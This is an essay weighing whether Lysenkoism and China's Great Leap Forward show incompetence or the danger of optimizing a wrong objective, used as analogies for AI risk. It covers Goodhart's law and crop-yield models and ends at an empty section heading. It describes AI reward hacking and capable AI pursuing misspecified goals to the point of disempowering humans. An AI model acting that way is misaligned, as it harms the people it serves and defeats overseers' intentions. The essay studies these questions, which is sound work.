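# Do Lysenkoism and the Great Leap Forward show incompetence or the danger of optimization?

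## Lysenkoism, the Great Leap Forward and Goodhart's law

Lysenkoism was a doctrine about plants and heredity, and also the political campaign that forced it on Soviet biology between the 1930s and 1964. It was named after the agronomist Trofim Lysenko (1898–1976), who rejected genetics and promised the Soviet leadership large, quick gains in crop yields. In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, began the Great Leap Forward, a drive to turn China from a poor farming country into an industrial and fully communist one within a few years. The government abandoned it in 1961, amid the deadliest famine in history.

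People who write about artificial intelligence cite both episodes as warnings of what happens when a powerful agent pursues one goal to the extreme. Whether they are good warnings depends on what went wrong, and popular accounts of that are partly inaccurate.

### Lysenko and Soviet biology

Lysenko came from a Ukrainian peasant family. In the 1920s he worked at a plant-breeding station in Azerbaijan, studying how cold affects the growth of crops. Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a spell of cold before it will flower, but a hard winter can kill it. Lysenko proposed moistening and chilling the seed, then sowing it in spring. He called this technique vernalization. Chilling the seed does enable the plant to flower, and researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied this effect before him, but *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky,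 2019) reports that they had not seen it raise yields.

Lysenko built a theory of heredity on vernalization. He held that a plant changed by its surroundings passes the change on to its offspring, which is known as the inheritance of acquired traits. If that were true, a breeder could "retrain" a variety instead of selecting one over many generations. Lysenko promised new varieties in two or three years, while geneticists asked for four or five. Geneticists already knew that vernalization did not produce heritable changes. By the late 1940s, Lysenko was also denying that plants of the same species compete with one another, which would mean that farmers could sow far more seed per hectare without loss.

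Lysenko dismissed statistics, which made his errors hard to expose on his own terms. In November 1929, four leading specialists called vernalization promising but advised thorough trials before anyone introduced it widely. The government ordered its use in the fields in 1931 anyway. By 1935 the method had proved hugely laborious and sometimes harmful, since the treated seed germinated less well. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin.

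Enforcement then grew harsher. In 1935 the government removed Nikolai Vavilov, a geneticist who had collected seeds from some fifty countries in the hope of ending hunger, from the presidency of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. Lysenko took the post in 1938. Between 1936 and 1938 the authorities shot 12 of the academy's 52 members on false charges. They arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

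Even so, universities kept teaching genetics until August 1948, when Lysenko told a session of the academy that the Party's Central Committee had approved his report. This made his doctrine official. Ministries closed laboratories and withdrew textbooks, and several thousand people lost their jobs or their rank. Meanwhile, Lysenko was promising Stalin a wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary Soviet wheat yielded 700 to 800.

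Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, also came to support Lysenko. A few genetics laboratories reopened within physics institutes in 1956 and 1957, but Lysenko kept official backing until the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964.

### The Soviet famine came before Lysenko's dominance

The dates do not support the common claim that Lysenko caused the Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933. In the late 1920s Stalin began forcing peasants into collective farms, and officials took their grain through compulsory deliveries to the state, known as procurement. The famine followed, and Borinskaya and colleagues estimate that it killed about 6 million people. Lysenko did not become director of a breeding institute in Odessa until 1934, and Siegelbaum's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko* places his rise to prominence in the mid-1930s.

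Because of the 1931 order, vernalized seed was already in the ground during the famine years, so the technique may have reduced the harvest somewhat. But Borinskaya and colleagues attribute the hunger to collectivization, the seizure of grain, drought and crop failure.

If anything, famine helped Lysenko. Hunger made Soviet leaders desperate for the kind of quick remedy he was offering, and after the famine the commissar for agriculture instructed Vavilov to give Lysenko full assistance. Something similar happened after the Second World War, when another famine killed about 2 million people and Stalin needed a remedy and somebody to blame.

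The correction matters for any lesson drawn from the case because it attributes some 6 million deaths to collectivization and seizure rather than to false science. Lysenko still did grave harm in the Soviet Union: a ruined science, persecuted scientists, and decades of farming advice that did not work.

### The Great Leap Forward

Lysenko's biology reached China through Soviet propaganda agencies from 1948. The Chinese government gave it a monopoly in teaching and research in 1952, then ended it in 1956 and restored western genetics to equal standing. So when the Great Leap began, no official rule required Chinese biologists to follow Lysenko, but farms still used some of his ideas.

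Schmalzer (2019), in *China's Great Leap Famine*, describes Mao's very broad aims, which were to out-produce Britain in steel, grow enough food for China and its allies, and end the divisions between city and countryside and between mental and manual work. The plan rested on what historians call Mao's voluntarism, an extraordinary faith that the masses, with revolutionary spirit and the Party's guidance, could overcome material obstacles. Anyone who voiced doubt risked being labelled a "rightist", which could be fatal.

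The people's commune was the main instrument of the Great Leap Forward. Officials merged existing collective farms into communes of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 members, and by the end of 1958 there were about 25,000 communes. They abolished private plots, stored grain in common and fed their members in communal dining halls. The halls were supposed to free women for work in the fields. They also gave the state more control over grain, because families that ate there had no stores of their own.

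Steel and grain were the measures of success. In August 1958 the Party leadership decided to double steel output within the year, with much of the increase to come from small "backyard" furnaces in the communes. Millions of people who knew nothing about metallurgy left farm work to run them. *What was the Great Leap Forward?*, an economic historian's account, describes them burning trees and then their own doors and furniture for fuel, and melting down their pots and pans to meet the projections. The country reached its target of 10.7 million tons, but more than 3 million tons were unusable. Grain quotas rose as well. The 1958 harvest was good, largely because of the weather, but many officials credited the new system and raised their expectations for the next harvest.

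New farming methods came with the quotas. Close planting meant sowing seed much more densely than usual, on Lysenko's assumption that plants of the same species do not compete with each other. Deep ploughing was meant to give crops stronger roots. The government also ran a mass campaign to kill sparrows, which eat insects as well as grain. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimate that the resulting crop losses, made worse by procurement, led to nearly two million excess deaths.

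Grain production fell across much of the country in 1959 and again in 1960. After each autumn harvest, the government took a share to feed the cities, pay for imported industrial equipment and hold in reserve. Rural people lived on what remained in the commune, and they could not look for food elsewhere because the government stopped them from migrating. In many places the stores from the 1959 harvest ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring.

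*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of published estimates of the death toll, from 16.5 million (Coale, 1981) to 45 million (Dikötter, 2010). Banister (1987) put it at 30 million. Even the lowest estimate is more than twice the toll of the Soviet famine.

The government blamed the famine on the weather, and for years called the period only the "three years of natural disasters". When Liu Shaoqi, then China's president, visited his home village in 1961, a peasant reportedly told him that the famine was three parts natural and seven parts man-made. Scholars have mostly moved toward the peasant's view, though they still argue about how much the weather contributed, and much more about which human decisions did the damage.

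### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

A few terms from AI research help to keep those decisions apart. An agent's *objective* is what its choices in fact aim at, whatever it says it wants and whatever anyone meant it to want. Its *world model* is its set of beliefs about what its actions will cause. An *optimizer* is an agent that searches among the actions open to it for those that score highest on its objective. In symbols, if $U$ is the objective and $M$ the world model, an optimizer picks the action $a$ that makes

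$$E_M[U \mid a]$$

as large as possible, where the expression stands for the score the agent expects from $a$ if its beliefs are right. *Optimization power* is how far the agent can really push the world toward high scores.

Writing it out is useful because $U$ and $M$ can go wrong separately. An agent may want something good but be badly mistaken about how to get it, or it may understand the world perfectly well but want the wrong thing.

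The last term is *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. For example, an education ministry that wants children to be good at arithmetic cannot observe ability directly, so it uses test scores, which track ability fairly well. It then starts paying teachers according to their pupils' scores. At first this may work as the ministry hoped, with teachers setting more practice and ability and scores rising together. After a while the teachers study past papers, drop whatever the examiners never ask, and drill the rest. Scores keep climbing while ability stalls or even declines. None of the teachers holds a false belief about the test, and scores no longer track ability as they used to partly because the teachers understand the test better.

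This is *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops tracking a goal once people pursue the measure hard as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it while writing about British monetary policy. In his wording, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target, comes from Strathern in 1997. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives both versions.

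Both wordings describe a tendency that depends on pressure. A test's results can stay informative for decades if nobody's pay or place depends on them. Later writers distinguish at least four ways the link between a measure and what it is meant to measure can fail.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also uses the school example, and adds one about a factory that was given a quota for the number of nails and made a huge number of tiny, useless ones. The paper calls the nail story apocryphal. China's steel drive is better documented and broadly similar. The campaign used tonnage as a measure of industrial strength and met its tonnage target, but over a quarter of the metal was useless.

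This vocabulary needs care when applied to governments, because a state contains many agents, each with its own $U$ and $M$. Mao, a provincial secretary and the head of a commune wanted and knew different things, so a report that deceived one of them might be a shrewd move by another. Calling them all "the planner" can hide the part of the government that failed.

### Why these cases come up in arguments about AI

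Developers train many AI systems to score well on some measurable reward. The reward is a proxy for what the developers want, so Goodhart's law applies to it. When a system finds a way to score well by means its designers did not want, researchers call it *reward hacking*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that such failures become more likely and more severe as systems become more capable. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines the most extreme version of this worry, an "extinction-level" Goodhart's law, which is roughly the claim that almost any goal anyone could specify would end in human extinction if something pursued it far enough. The paper asks what kind of model could be used to determine whether this claim is true, without trying to prove it, and finds that earlier work on Goodhart's law had not addressed that question directly.

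Nobody has yet observed a superintelligent system pursuing a bad objective, so people who fear one look for the closest historical parallel. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* explains that warnings about a technology that has never existed are easy to dismiss as fearmongering, so it pairs thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong with concrete precedents. The Great Leap looks like an obvious candidate because it had a leader with immense power, a short list of numerical targets, and a population that could neither refuse nor leave.

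Its leaders were also wrong about many things, which is why people disagree about its value as a warning. On the *incompetence reading*, the disasters came from false beliefs, such as that crowded wheat thrives or that the granaries were full, so they are weak evidence about a capable optimizer, which would not hold such beliefs. On the *optimization reading*, the disasters came from forcing a narrow objective on a whole society, and a planner with better beliefs would have pursued that objective more effectively and done more harm.

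## The argument that these disasters show incompetence

Nobody appears to have published a full argument for either reading. People in debates about AI usually mention Lysenko or the Great Leap in a forum comment or as one item in a long list of analogies, so the premises below are a reconstruction. Some premises are about history and others are about AI, and each reading also needs a conceptual premise to connect the two. Better historical evidence can therefore weaken either argument without settling what a capable AI would do.

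### The incompetence reading

1. The campaigns did their damage because the people in charge believed false things, such as that crowded wheat thrives. (Historical)
2. A highly capable AI would not believe such things. (About AI)
3. If a disaster happened because an agent held a false belief, it is weak evidence about agents that do not hold that belief. (Conceptual)

So the campaigns are weak evidence about highly capable AI. If the argument works, it removes only one historical warning and doesn't affect the other reasons for worrying about AI.

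A commenter in an online discussion of AI risk came closest to stating this argument directly. The commenter agreed that a far more intelligent Stalin would be terrifying, but doubted that a smarter and more powerful Mao would have done worse than the real one, because Mao killed millions through policies meant to improve people's lives. The commenter also found it hard to imagine a computer advising Mao that peasants could live on 500 calories a day, unless someone was trying to get the wrong answer.

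Another participant rejected the historical premise, arguing that the famines under Stalin and Mao make sense as power politics. Peasants who grow their own food can withdraw from the state's economy, so a regime that wants control over them has to take the food. In this view, leaders who reasoned this way understood the consequences. One commenter suggested that Mao seems to have known that people were starving, but distinguished learning of deaths partway through a policy from choosing them at the outset. The commenter admitted not knowing enough about China to say which had happened. None of these comments offers much evidence, but they show where the disagreement lies.

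The conceptual premise came up separately in an exchange about whether China's record is worse than that of the United States and what that implies for who should build advanced AI. One participant held that the Great Leap was a mistake made with good intentions, and so a poor basis for predicting future abuse. The other replied that a government which does great harm by accident is likely to do so again, and that the harm is what matters. The first conceded that the episode was some evidence of a tendency to cause harm, but asked whether mistakes become rarer as understanding and capacity grow. The other answered that historically they have not.

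Both sides have a point, because a disaster is evidence about any agent that still has the flaw that caused it. If the cause was ignorance of how wheat grows, an agronomy textbook would remove it. But a textbook would not help much if the cause was a system that punished people for reporting bad news, and that system's next disaster might be outside agriculture.

The premise about AI depends heavily on what "capable" means. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that a truly brilliant AI would not blunder in such ways. If capability includes having accurate beliefs, this is close to true by definition, but the AI systems that gain great power may not be capable in that sense. The Soviet and Chinese governments had enormous power over their people despite having inaccurate beliefs about farming.

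General competence also does not guarantee competence on every subject. Kragh (2012), in *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism*, points out that political repression did not cause a general decline in Soviet science, and that Lysenkoism is much less representative of how ideology and science interacted than people usually assume. It is therefore risky to treat Lysenko as typical, but a state with strong science could still go badly wrong in one field for decades.

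### The optimization reading

1. The campaigns did their damage because a powerful state forced a narrow objective on people who could not refuse. (Historical)
2. An agent with a wrong objective does more harm as its world model becomes more accurate, because it gets better at achieving that objective. (Conceptual)
3. Highly capable AI systems are likely to have wrong objectives, and enough power to pursue them. (About AI)

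So the campaigns are evidence of a danger from capable AI, and they probably understate it.

An early version of this appears in the forum thread *Ben Goertzel*, which discusses an October 2010 essay by Goertzel, an AI researcher. He had rejected the idea that advanced AI would probably be disastrous unless its builders could prove it friendly. One commenter answered that "insane optimizers" are already everywhere: parties that chase campaign funds, companies that chase money without creating value, and governments that chase GDP growth they cannot sustain. Arguably none of these is as intelligent as a well-educated person. The commenter asked how people would restrain something smarter if they cannot stop these.

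*Precedents for the Unprecedented* discusses similar material at greater length. Its section on misaligned optimization uses a version of the nail-factory story in which the quota is set in tons and the useless nails are huge rather than tiny. The essay stresses that the factory was accurately pursuing the metric it had been given, not malfunctioning.

The essay discusses the Great Leap in a separate section on groups that press ahead with plans they expect to end terribly. It asserts that many Chinese officials knew the targets could not be met without famine, and that propaganda, fear and competition to report good numbers kept the policies going. It compares these officials to the people building AI, in an industry that chases benchmark scores while suppressing signs of danger. Although the essay was written to collect precedents for dangerous superintelligence, it does not use the Great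 Leap as its example of a competent optimizer with a bad objective.

*What history can teach us about A.I.’s Great Leap Forward* (Auty, 2023), an opinion piece, also draws lessons for AI from the campaign. Amundsen (2026), in *The AI Great Leap Forward (a warning)*, discusses an essay by Lee Han Chung and compares the campaign to the current rush to adopt AI, recalling how local officials inflated production figures to protect their positions. Amundsen's warning is about human institutions behaving foolishly around a new technology, so it could be entirely right even if a superintelligent AI would never make that kind of error.

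The conceptual premise has better support than the historical one, but that support comes from work on AI rather than from history. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that an AI may know what people wanted and still not do it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions catastrophe comes from an AI's competence rather than its incompetence.

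*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates how an objective can be wrong without leaving anything out. It considers two quantities, meals prepared and customer satisfaction, and an objective that rises with both of them. Only some combinations are physically possible, and the highest-scoring one gives up customer satisfaction completely in order to prepare more meals. A toy version is easy to write down. Let $m$ be meals and $s$ be satisfaction, neither of them negative, with limited resources so that $m + s \le 1$. If the objective is

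$$V = 3m + s,$$

then $V$ is largest at $m = 1$, $s = 0$. The objective does give credit for satisfaction, but every unit of resources earns more when spent on meals. Applied to the Great Leap, this means that a leadership could have placed some value on peasants' welfare and still have sacrificed it entirely at the margin for steel or grain deliveries.

The paper shows that catastrophe is possible for a wide class of alignment tests and environments, but not that it is likely. Estimating a probability would require assumptions about which wrong objectives an AI is likely to end up with, and the paper's model includes none.

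*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) in effect uses this gap to challenge the premise about AI. Because developers train AI systems on proxies, it is plausible that some systems will be misaligned in the weak sense of having some undesirable goals, but it does not follow that such a system would disempower humanity. The paper argues that this would require a much stronger form of misalignment, and it offers two candidates. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent assigns far less disvalue than it should to some kinds of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", an agent values some other goal so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the disvalue of disempowering people.

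The same distinction applies to the historical cases. A government that set a clumsy steel target was misaligned with its people's interests in the weak sense. It would be a precedent for the feared kind of AI only if its leaders gave rural deaths very little weight, or took them into account and judged industrialization more important. A bad target alone doesn't show that the leaders had either set of values.

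If the historical premise were false, the rest of the optimization reading would remain as a theoretical argument about AI, but without this precedent. The two historical premises can also both be true, each of different decisions within the same campaign.

### Corporations, governments and the missing catastrophe

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) objects that if powerful agents with the wrong objectives are so dangerous, existing organizations should have shown it by now. Grace first sets out the usual case for existential risk from AI: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, will probably want outcomes about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and will be able to take control of the future. Grace then repeats the case with "corporation" in place of "AI system".

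Most of the original argument also applies to corporations. Pursuing goals is valuable for them, a company that pursues only revenue may do well for a time before it starts to harm society, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that humanity would want. Corporations also command far more intelligence than any individual. The argument seems to prove too much, because it implies that corporations are on course to destroy the world, when in fact they cause real problems that people and other organizations mostly manage to contain.

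Grace anticipates the obvious answers that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, that they are not smart enough, or that they are not coherent enough. Any of these might be correct, but then anyone making the argument about AI has to name the relevant feature and show that AI systems will differ from corporations in that respect. Grace still regards existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

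A corporation can understand its market very well and still do limited damage, because competitors, courts and its own staff constrain it. This objection therefore doesn't depend on false beliefs, and it gives optimists a second argument that would hold even if the incompetence reading failed.

One reply to Grace is that the method is sound but the choice of organization is wrong. The largest risks from AI should come from the most powerful systems, so the fair comparison is with the most powerful human organizations, which are governments. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them many times. Some have seized a great deal of power and brought disaster on huge numbers of people. Corporations might have behaved the same way if governments had let them keep nuclear weapons.

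The reply imagines contacting a sister Earth that has no organization larger than a family. Its inhabitants expect large organizations to be productive, but some worry about a global catastrophe, and they ask for advice. The reply argues that it would be a mistake to tell them only about our experience with corporations and leave out governments. However, no government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems able to last forever. The reply considers it plausible but not probable that technological or economic change will end those limits. It concludes that it is unclear whether the record of governments supports the worry or weakens it.

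This seems the better comparison for the Great Leap in particular. Members of a commune could not leave, whereas a company's workers can resign and its customers can usually buy elsewhere. There was also no higher authority that could overrule the Party. But the campaign ended after about three years with the Party still in charge, so it is a precedent for mass death under an unchecked objective, not for permanent loss of control.

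It is also unclear how much any organization can reveal about superintelligence. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organizations have something like preferences and a lot of optimization power, but reports that the AI-risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser did not think they should count as intelligences, because they are less versatile than humans. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* accepts that corporations are superintelligent in a limited sense. They come closest to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than present human groups.

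A contributor to *What's the difference between GAI and a government?* (GAI means general AI) suggests that time has been the main limit on governments and corporations, since their efforts to improve themselves are slow and unreliable. If that is right, their record offers little reassurance about an agent that could improve itself quickly.

### Three tests for a historical case

Each campaign bundled together many decisions by many people, so asking whether the Great Leap as a whole was incompetence or optimization is unlikely to get far. It is more useful to take one decision at a time and ask:

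1. Did the quantity the campaign aimed at rise?
2. Would the decision-maker, told the truth, have acted differently?
3. Did the false belief itself arise from pursuit of the target?

If the quantity a campaign aimed to raise fell instead, the campaign failed at its own goal, as the incompetence reading would predict. A state that wanted more grain, and had the power to reorganize every farm in the country, ended up with less. If the quantity rose while people suffered and lost things they needed, the case fits the optimization reading. China's steel drive appears at first to fit that reading, since it reached its tonnage target.

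However, the answer depends on which quantity counts as the target. *Killing Sparrows to Grow* describes how Mao declared sparrows a national pest and in May 1958 called on the whole population, down to five-year-olds, to help kill them. People killed uncounted millions of sparrows. By the end of the year farmers were noticing far more locusts and other insects, which later devastated crops. The campaign was a success if the target was dead sparrows, but a disaster if it was grain. Grain itself can be measured as the amount harvested, reported or delivered to the state, and these need not move together. The most defensible choice of target is the quantity that officials' decisions served, which may differ from the one in the slogans.

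The question about the truth can be put in the notation introduced earlier. Keep the decision-maker's objective $U$ fixed, and replace the world model $M$ with an accurate one, $M^*$. Let $a_M$ be the action actually taken, $a_{M^*}$ the action that the same decision-maker would have taken with accurate beliefs, and $H(a)$ the harm that an action really causes. There are three possibilities:

$$H(a_{M^*}) < H(a_M), \qquad H(a_{M^*}) \approx H(a_M), \qquad H(a_{M^*}) > H(a_M).$$

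If accurate beliefs would have greatly reduced the harm from a decision, the incompetence reading is right about that decision. If they would have made little difference, the false belief did not cause the harm, and the planner's objective is the most likely cause. The full optimization reading requires a stronger claim, that a better-informed planner does more harm.

Even if better-informed leaders would have acted differently, they might not have done less harm. If China's leaders had understood how useless much of the backyard steel would be, they might have sent the workers back to the harvest. But they might also have kept the tonnage target and moved even more workers into proper steelworks, which would have produced less scrap but left fewer people to bring in the crops.

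This is the hardest of the three questions because it concerns something that did not happen. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* asserts that many insiders knew the targets were impossible, but even if they did, the person setting the targets may not have known. The best available evidence of what that person believed is usually what they did after accurate reports arrived.

Whether the disasters show incompetence also depends on where the false belief came from. Lysenko's doctrine about crowded plants had reached China years before the Great Leap set its targets. If a belief like that did the damage, it looks like an ordinary scientific error, which better science would correct, and the incompetence reading holds. But if officials reported harvests that did not exist because admitting a shortfall was dangerous, the leaders were still mistaken, as the incompetence reading says, but they were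 mistaken because they were pushing so hard for grain, and pushing harder would have left them even worse informed.

This problem carries over to AI only if an AI has something like subordinates with reasons to lie to it. A single system that observes the world for itself might not. Companies that develop AI do have staff and test scores that can mislead them, so a false belief produced by a target is a closer precedent for the developers than for the AI.

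Some beliefs can't be attributed wholly to incompetence or to optimization. Stalin's government was under pressure to raise yields quickly, and Lysenko promised faster results than the geneticists did. The government did not invent his theory to meet a quota, but the pressure influenced which of the available beliefs it adopted.

The tests can also give conflicting results for a single decision. The sparrow campaign met its immediate target, but a government that understood how many insects sparrows eat would probably have left them alone. The strongest evidence for the optimization reading would be a case where the targeted quantity rose and the person in charge received accurate reports but continued or intensified the policy. For the incompetence reading, it would be a policy that failed by its own measure and that its author dropped on learning the facts.

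## What mistaken farming doctrine did to harvests

The incompetence reading is most convincing where a policy reduced the harvest it was meant to increase. Vernalization, close planting, deep ploughing and the killing of sparrows all seem to fit, though the evidence is much better for the sparrows than for the other three.

### Why the techniques failed

Winter cereals need a period of cold before they flower, which keeps seedlings that come up in autumn from flowering straight away and losing their grain to frost. Spring cereals need little or no cold. TheCollector's *Trofim Lysenko* points out that farmers had noticed this difference for generations. Lysenko was right that farmers could chill the seed of a winter variety, sow it in spring and still get grain.

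But a farmer who wants to sow in spring can usually use a spring variety. Cold treatment removes an obstacle to flowering but does not give the plant more of the light, water and nitrogen that limit its grain yield. Lysenko extended the treatment even to spring varieties, which had hardly any such obstacle. At best the crop ripened a few days earlier, which could help in districts where hot winds dry out the fields in early summer.

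The treatment also damaged the seed. Workers had to wet the grain enough to start germination but not enough to let it sprout, then keep it cool and turn it for days or weeks. Seed in that state bruises easily and goes mouldy if it gets too warm. Burda reports in *Revelations in Science* that farms had to sow twice as much seed to make up for the damaged kernels, and that the treatment increased the risk of covered smut, a fungal disease.

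Close planting fails because plants of the same species need the same things from the same patch of ground. Suppose that a wheat plant with no neighbours yields $w_0$ grams of grain. A simple model of crowding says that with $d$ plants per square metre, each one yields

$$w = \frac{w_0}{1 + c\,d},$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the plants compete. The harvest per square metre is then

$$Y = w\,d = \frac{w_0\,d}{1 + c\,d}.$$

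The harvest $Y$ rises quickly at first and then flattens below a ceiling of $w_0/c$. Near the ceiling, extra plants add almost nothing to the harvest, and each one still uses up a seed that somebody could have eaten. Lysenko's doctrine amounts to setting $c = 0$, which gives $Y = w_0 d$, so doubling the seed would double the harvest.

Real wheat yields fall below this curve, and past a certain density the harvest shrinks. Crowded plants grow tall and thin in each other's shade, so they fall over more easily, and fungal diseases spread through the damp, still air between them.

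Lysenko defended crowding plants in a 1947 newspaper article by pointing out that wolves harm rabbits far more than other rabbits do, and that weeds choke a thin stand of wheat but not a thick one. He was right about the weeds, and they are a good reason not to sow too thinly, but it doesn't follow that wheat plants never compete with each other.

He applied the same idea to trees. Late in Stalin's rule he ran much of a plan to plant forests across the steppe, and had the trees planted close together so that they would "cooperate". *Making Sense of the Lysenko Affair* (Flores, 2021) describes the result as a great failure, although the newspapers kept announcing successes. *Getting Started on Lysenkoism* (Young, 1978) gives an estimate that "cluster planting", apparently the same technique, wasted a billion roubles.

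Deep ploughing began from the sensible observation that ploughing a little deeper than usual breaks up compacted soil, which can block roots. But during the Great Leap, some communes dug down a metre or more. Most of a field's organic matter and much of its usable nitrogen are near the surface, so digging that deep buries the fertile soil beyond the reach of seedlings and replaces it with poor subsoil. The digging also took an enormous amount of labour when millions of people had left the fields to make steel.

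It is hard to say how much grain China lost to close planting and deep ploughing, because they were introduced at the same time as the communes, the quotas and the steel drive, and the official harvest figures for those years are unreliable. The effect of the campaign against sparrows is easier to study because some counties had many more sparrows than others.

### The sparrow study

In 1955, while the government was drafting a long-term plan for agriculture, farmers complained that sparrows were eating their grain. Mao then put sparrows on a list of four pests that the country should eliminate within seven years, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. The complaint was accurate but incomplete. Sparrows live mostly on grain and other crops in winter, but in spring and summer they eat large numbers of insects, which can make up 70 to 80% of the diet of fledglings.

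Many Chinese scientists objected to killing the sparrows. The best known was Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told Mao that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744. Insect pests had then multiplied, and Frederick had to bring in sparrows from abroad. Zhu also described cities in the United States and Australia that had imported sparrows to control pests. He asked for more research on the birds' harms and benefits before the government decided, but Mao went ahead.

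The campaign reportedly killed about two billion sparrows in 1958 and 1959. VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), an interview with Shaoda Wang, who co-wrote the 2025 sparrow study, explains that researchers doubt this number because local officials had political reasons to exaggerate. There was also no reliable count of sparrows from before the campaign.

Frank and colleagues therefore estimated how suitable each county was for sparrows. They used modern sightings from eBird, a database of birdwatchers' records, to work out the range of temperature, rainfall, elevation and soil in which sparrows live. Counties with conditions well inside that range scored high and presumably had more sparrows to lose.

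The harvest figures come from county gazetteers, local histories that committees of local experts compiled mostly in the 1990s, when the compilers no longer needed to please Beijing with their figures for 1958. The sample covers 610 rural counties from 1954 to 1965, of which 421 grew rice and 495 grew wheat. The gazetteers show a steeper fall in harvests during the famine than even the government's corrected provincial statistics do.

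The study then compares how harvests changed in counties with higher and lower scores. Its basic equation is

$$Y_{ct} = \sum_{\tau \neq 1957} \beta_\tau \, S_c \, \mathbf{1}\{t = \tau\} + \phi_c + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{ct}.$$

Here $Y_{ct}$ is the harvest of county $c$ in year $t$, $S_c$ is the county's sparrow score, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ is the error. The term $\phi_c$ absorbs permanent differences between counties, such as soil, and $\lambda_t$ absorbs anything that affected all counties in the same year. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ measures how much more the harvest changed between 1957 and year $\tau$ in sparrow-friendly counties than in others. If the campaign caused the damage, $\beta_\tau$ should be close to zero before 1958 and negative afterwards.

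Frank and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Before the campaign, harvests in sparrow-friendly counties were not falling behind. From 1958 to 1961, a sparrow-suitability score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rice harvest 5.3% smaller and a wheat harvest 8.7% smaller. Many of the single-year estimates are imprecise, but the estimates for all four years combined are clearer.

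According to VoxDev, the researchers found no strong relationship between a county's sparrow score and measures of other Great Leap policies. This is evidence against the possibility that sparrow-friendly counties had officials who carried out every policy more zealously. Allowing for those policies, including local growth in steel production, barely changed the results. The sparrow-friendly counties also did not reduce the area they sowed. Their output of sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, rose, though the increase is clear only from 1962, after the government had let farmers grow them for their own use.

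Scaled up to the whole country, the estimates imply that killing sparrows reduced harvests by about 23 million tons of rice and 4 million tons of wheat between 1959 and 1961. That is 19.6% of the fall in output during the famine, a large share for a single mistake. Other causes, including other mistakes about farming, account for the rest.

The estimate of deaths is less certain. In 1960, the worst year, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, against an average of 33.9. Frank and colleagues assume that deaths rise in proportion to the score, and extrapolate from such figures to 1.95 million deaths, or about 6.5% of the famine's total. But over the four years from 1958 to 1961, the effect of the score on deaths is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A cruder comparison of counties above and below the median score does show a clear increase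 of about 5 deaths per 1,000 people a year over the same period. Frank and colleagues also doubt that the loss of sparrows would have killed so many people without rigid grain quotas.

### Quotas rose where harvests fell

The study also offers some evidence that officials did not understand that killing sparrows would bring insects. Frank and colleagues found that during the campaign, sparrow-friendly counties had to deliver more grain relative to other counties, even as their harvests fell further. The gap was widest in 1960 and closed only after that. If officials had foreseen the insects, they would have expected smaller harvests where sparrows had been most common, and reduced the quotas there.

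Frank and colleagues think the likely reason is that the central government expected these counties to benefit most from the campaign. In 1960 Tan Zhenlin, a vice premier, declared it a clear success and said that "crop yield has been growing steadily". Tan may not have believed everything he said in the campaign's defense, but the quotas also suggest that the government thought it was working.

This inference has weaknesses. Local officials in those counties may have exaggerated their harvests more than others did, which could have raised their quotas regardless of what Beijing believed about sparrows. In the simple averages, the share of the crop that the state took also rose only slightly more in counties with above-median scores (from 21.5% to 29.2%) than in the rest (from 25.5% to 32.4%). Still, these figures give little if any sign that the government knew it was destroying its own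 harvest.

### The reversal in 1960

In 1959 insect outbreaks spread through the countryside, and trees in many cities lost their leaves. Scientists renewed their objections. In November Zhang Jinfu, the Party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat, with a summary of foreign research. Mao read it and had it passed on to the academy's scientists, who held two conferences and formed a team to investigate further. In March 1960 he decided that the killing of sparrows should stop, and in April the government replaced them with bedbugs on the list of pests.

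By then hardly any sparrows were left in most of the country. China reportedly imported 250,000 from the Soviet Union, though Frank and colleagues had difficulty confirming this. Rice and wheat harvests in the affected counties returned to their earlier levels only around 1964 or 1965.

Officials listed sparrows as a pest to save grain and ended up with less of it, so by the first of the three tests, the campaign failed on its own terms. The second test is whether the truth would have changed the decision. We usually have to guess, but here the same leader, who still wanted more grain, dropped the policy about four months after receiving a detailed report. In the earlier notation, the action changed when $M$ improved, while $U$ apparently stayed the same.

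Mao could easily give up the campaign against sparrows, though, because it had already killed nearly all of them. Dropping a grain quota would have been harder while the cities and the export trade still depended on it. The reversal is good evidence that Mao was wrong about the birds, but weak evidence of what he would have done if admitting a mistake had meant giving up something he needed.

### What vernalization did to Soviet yields

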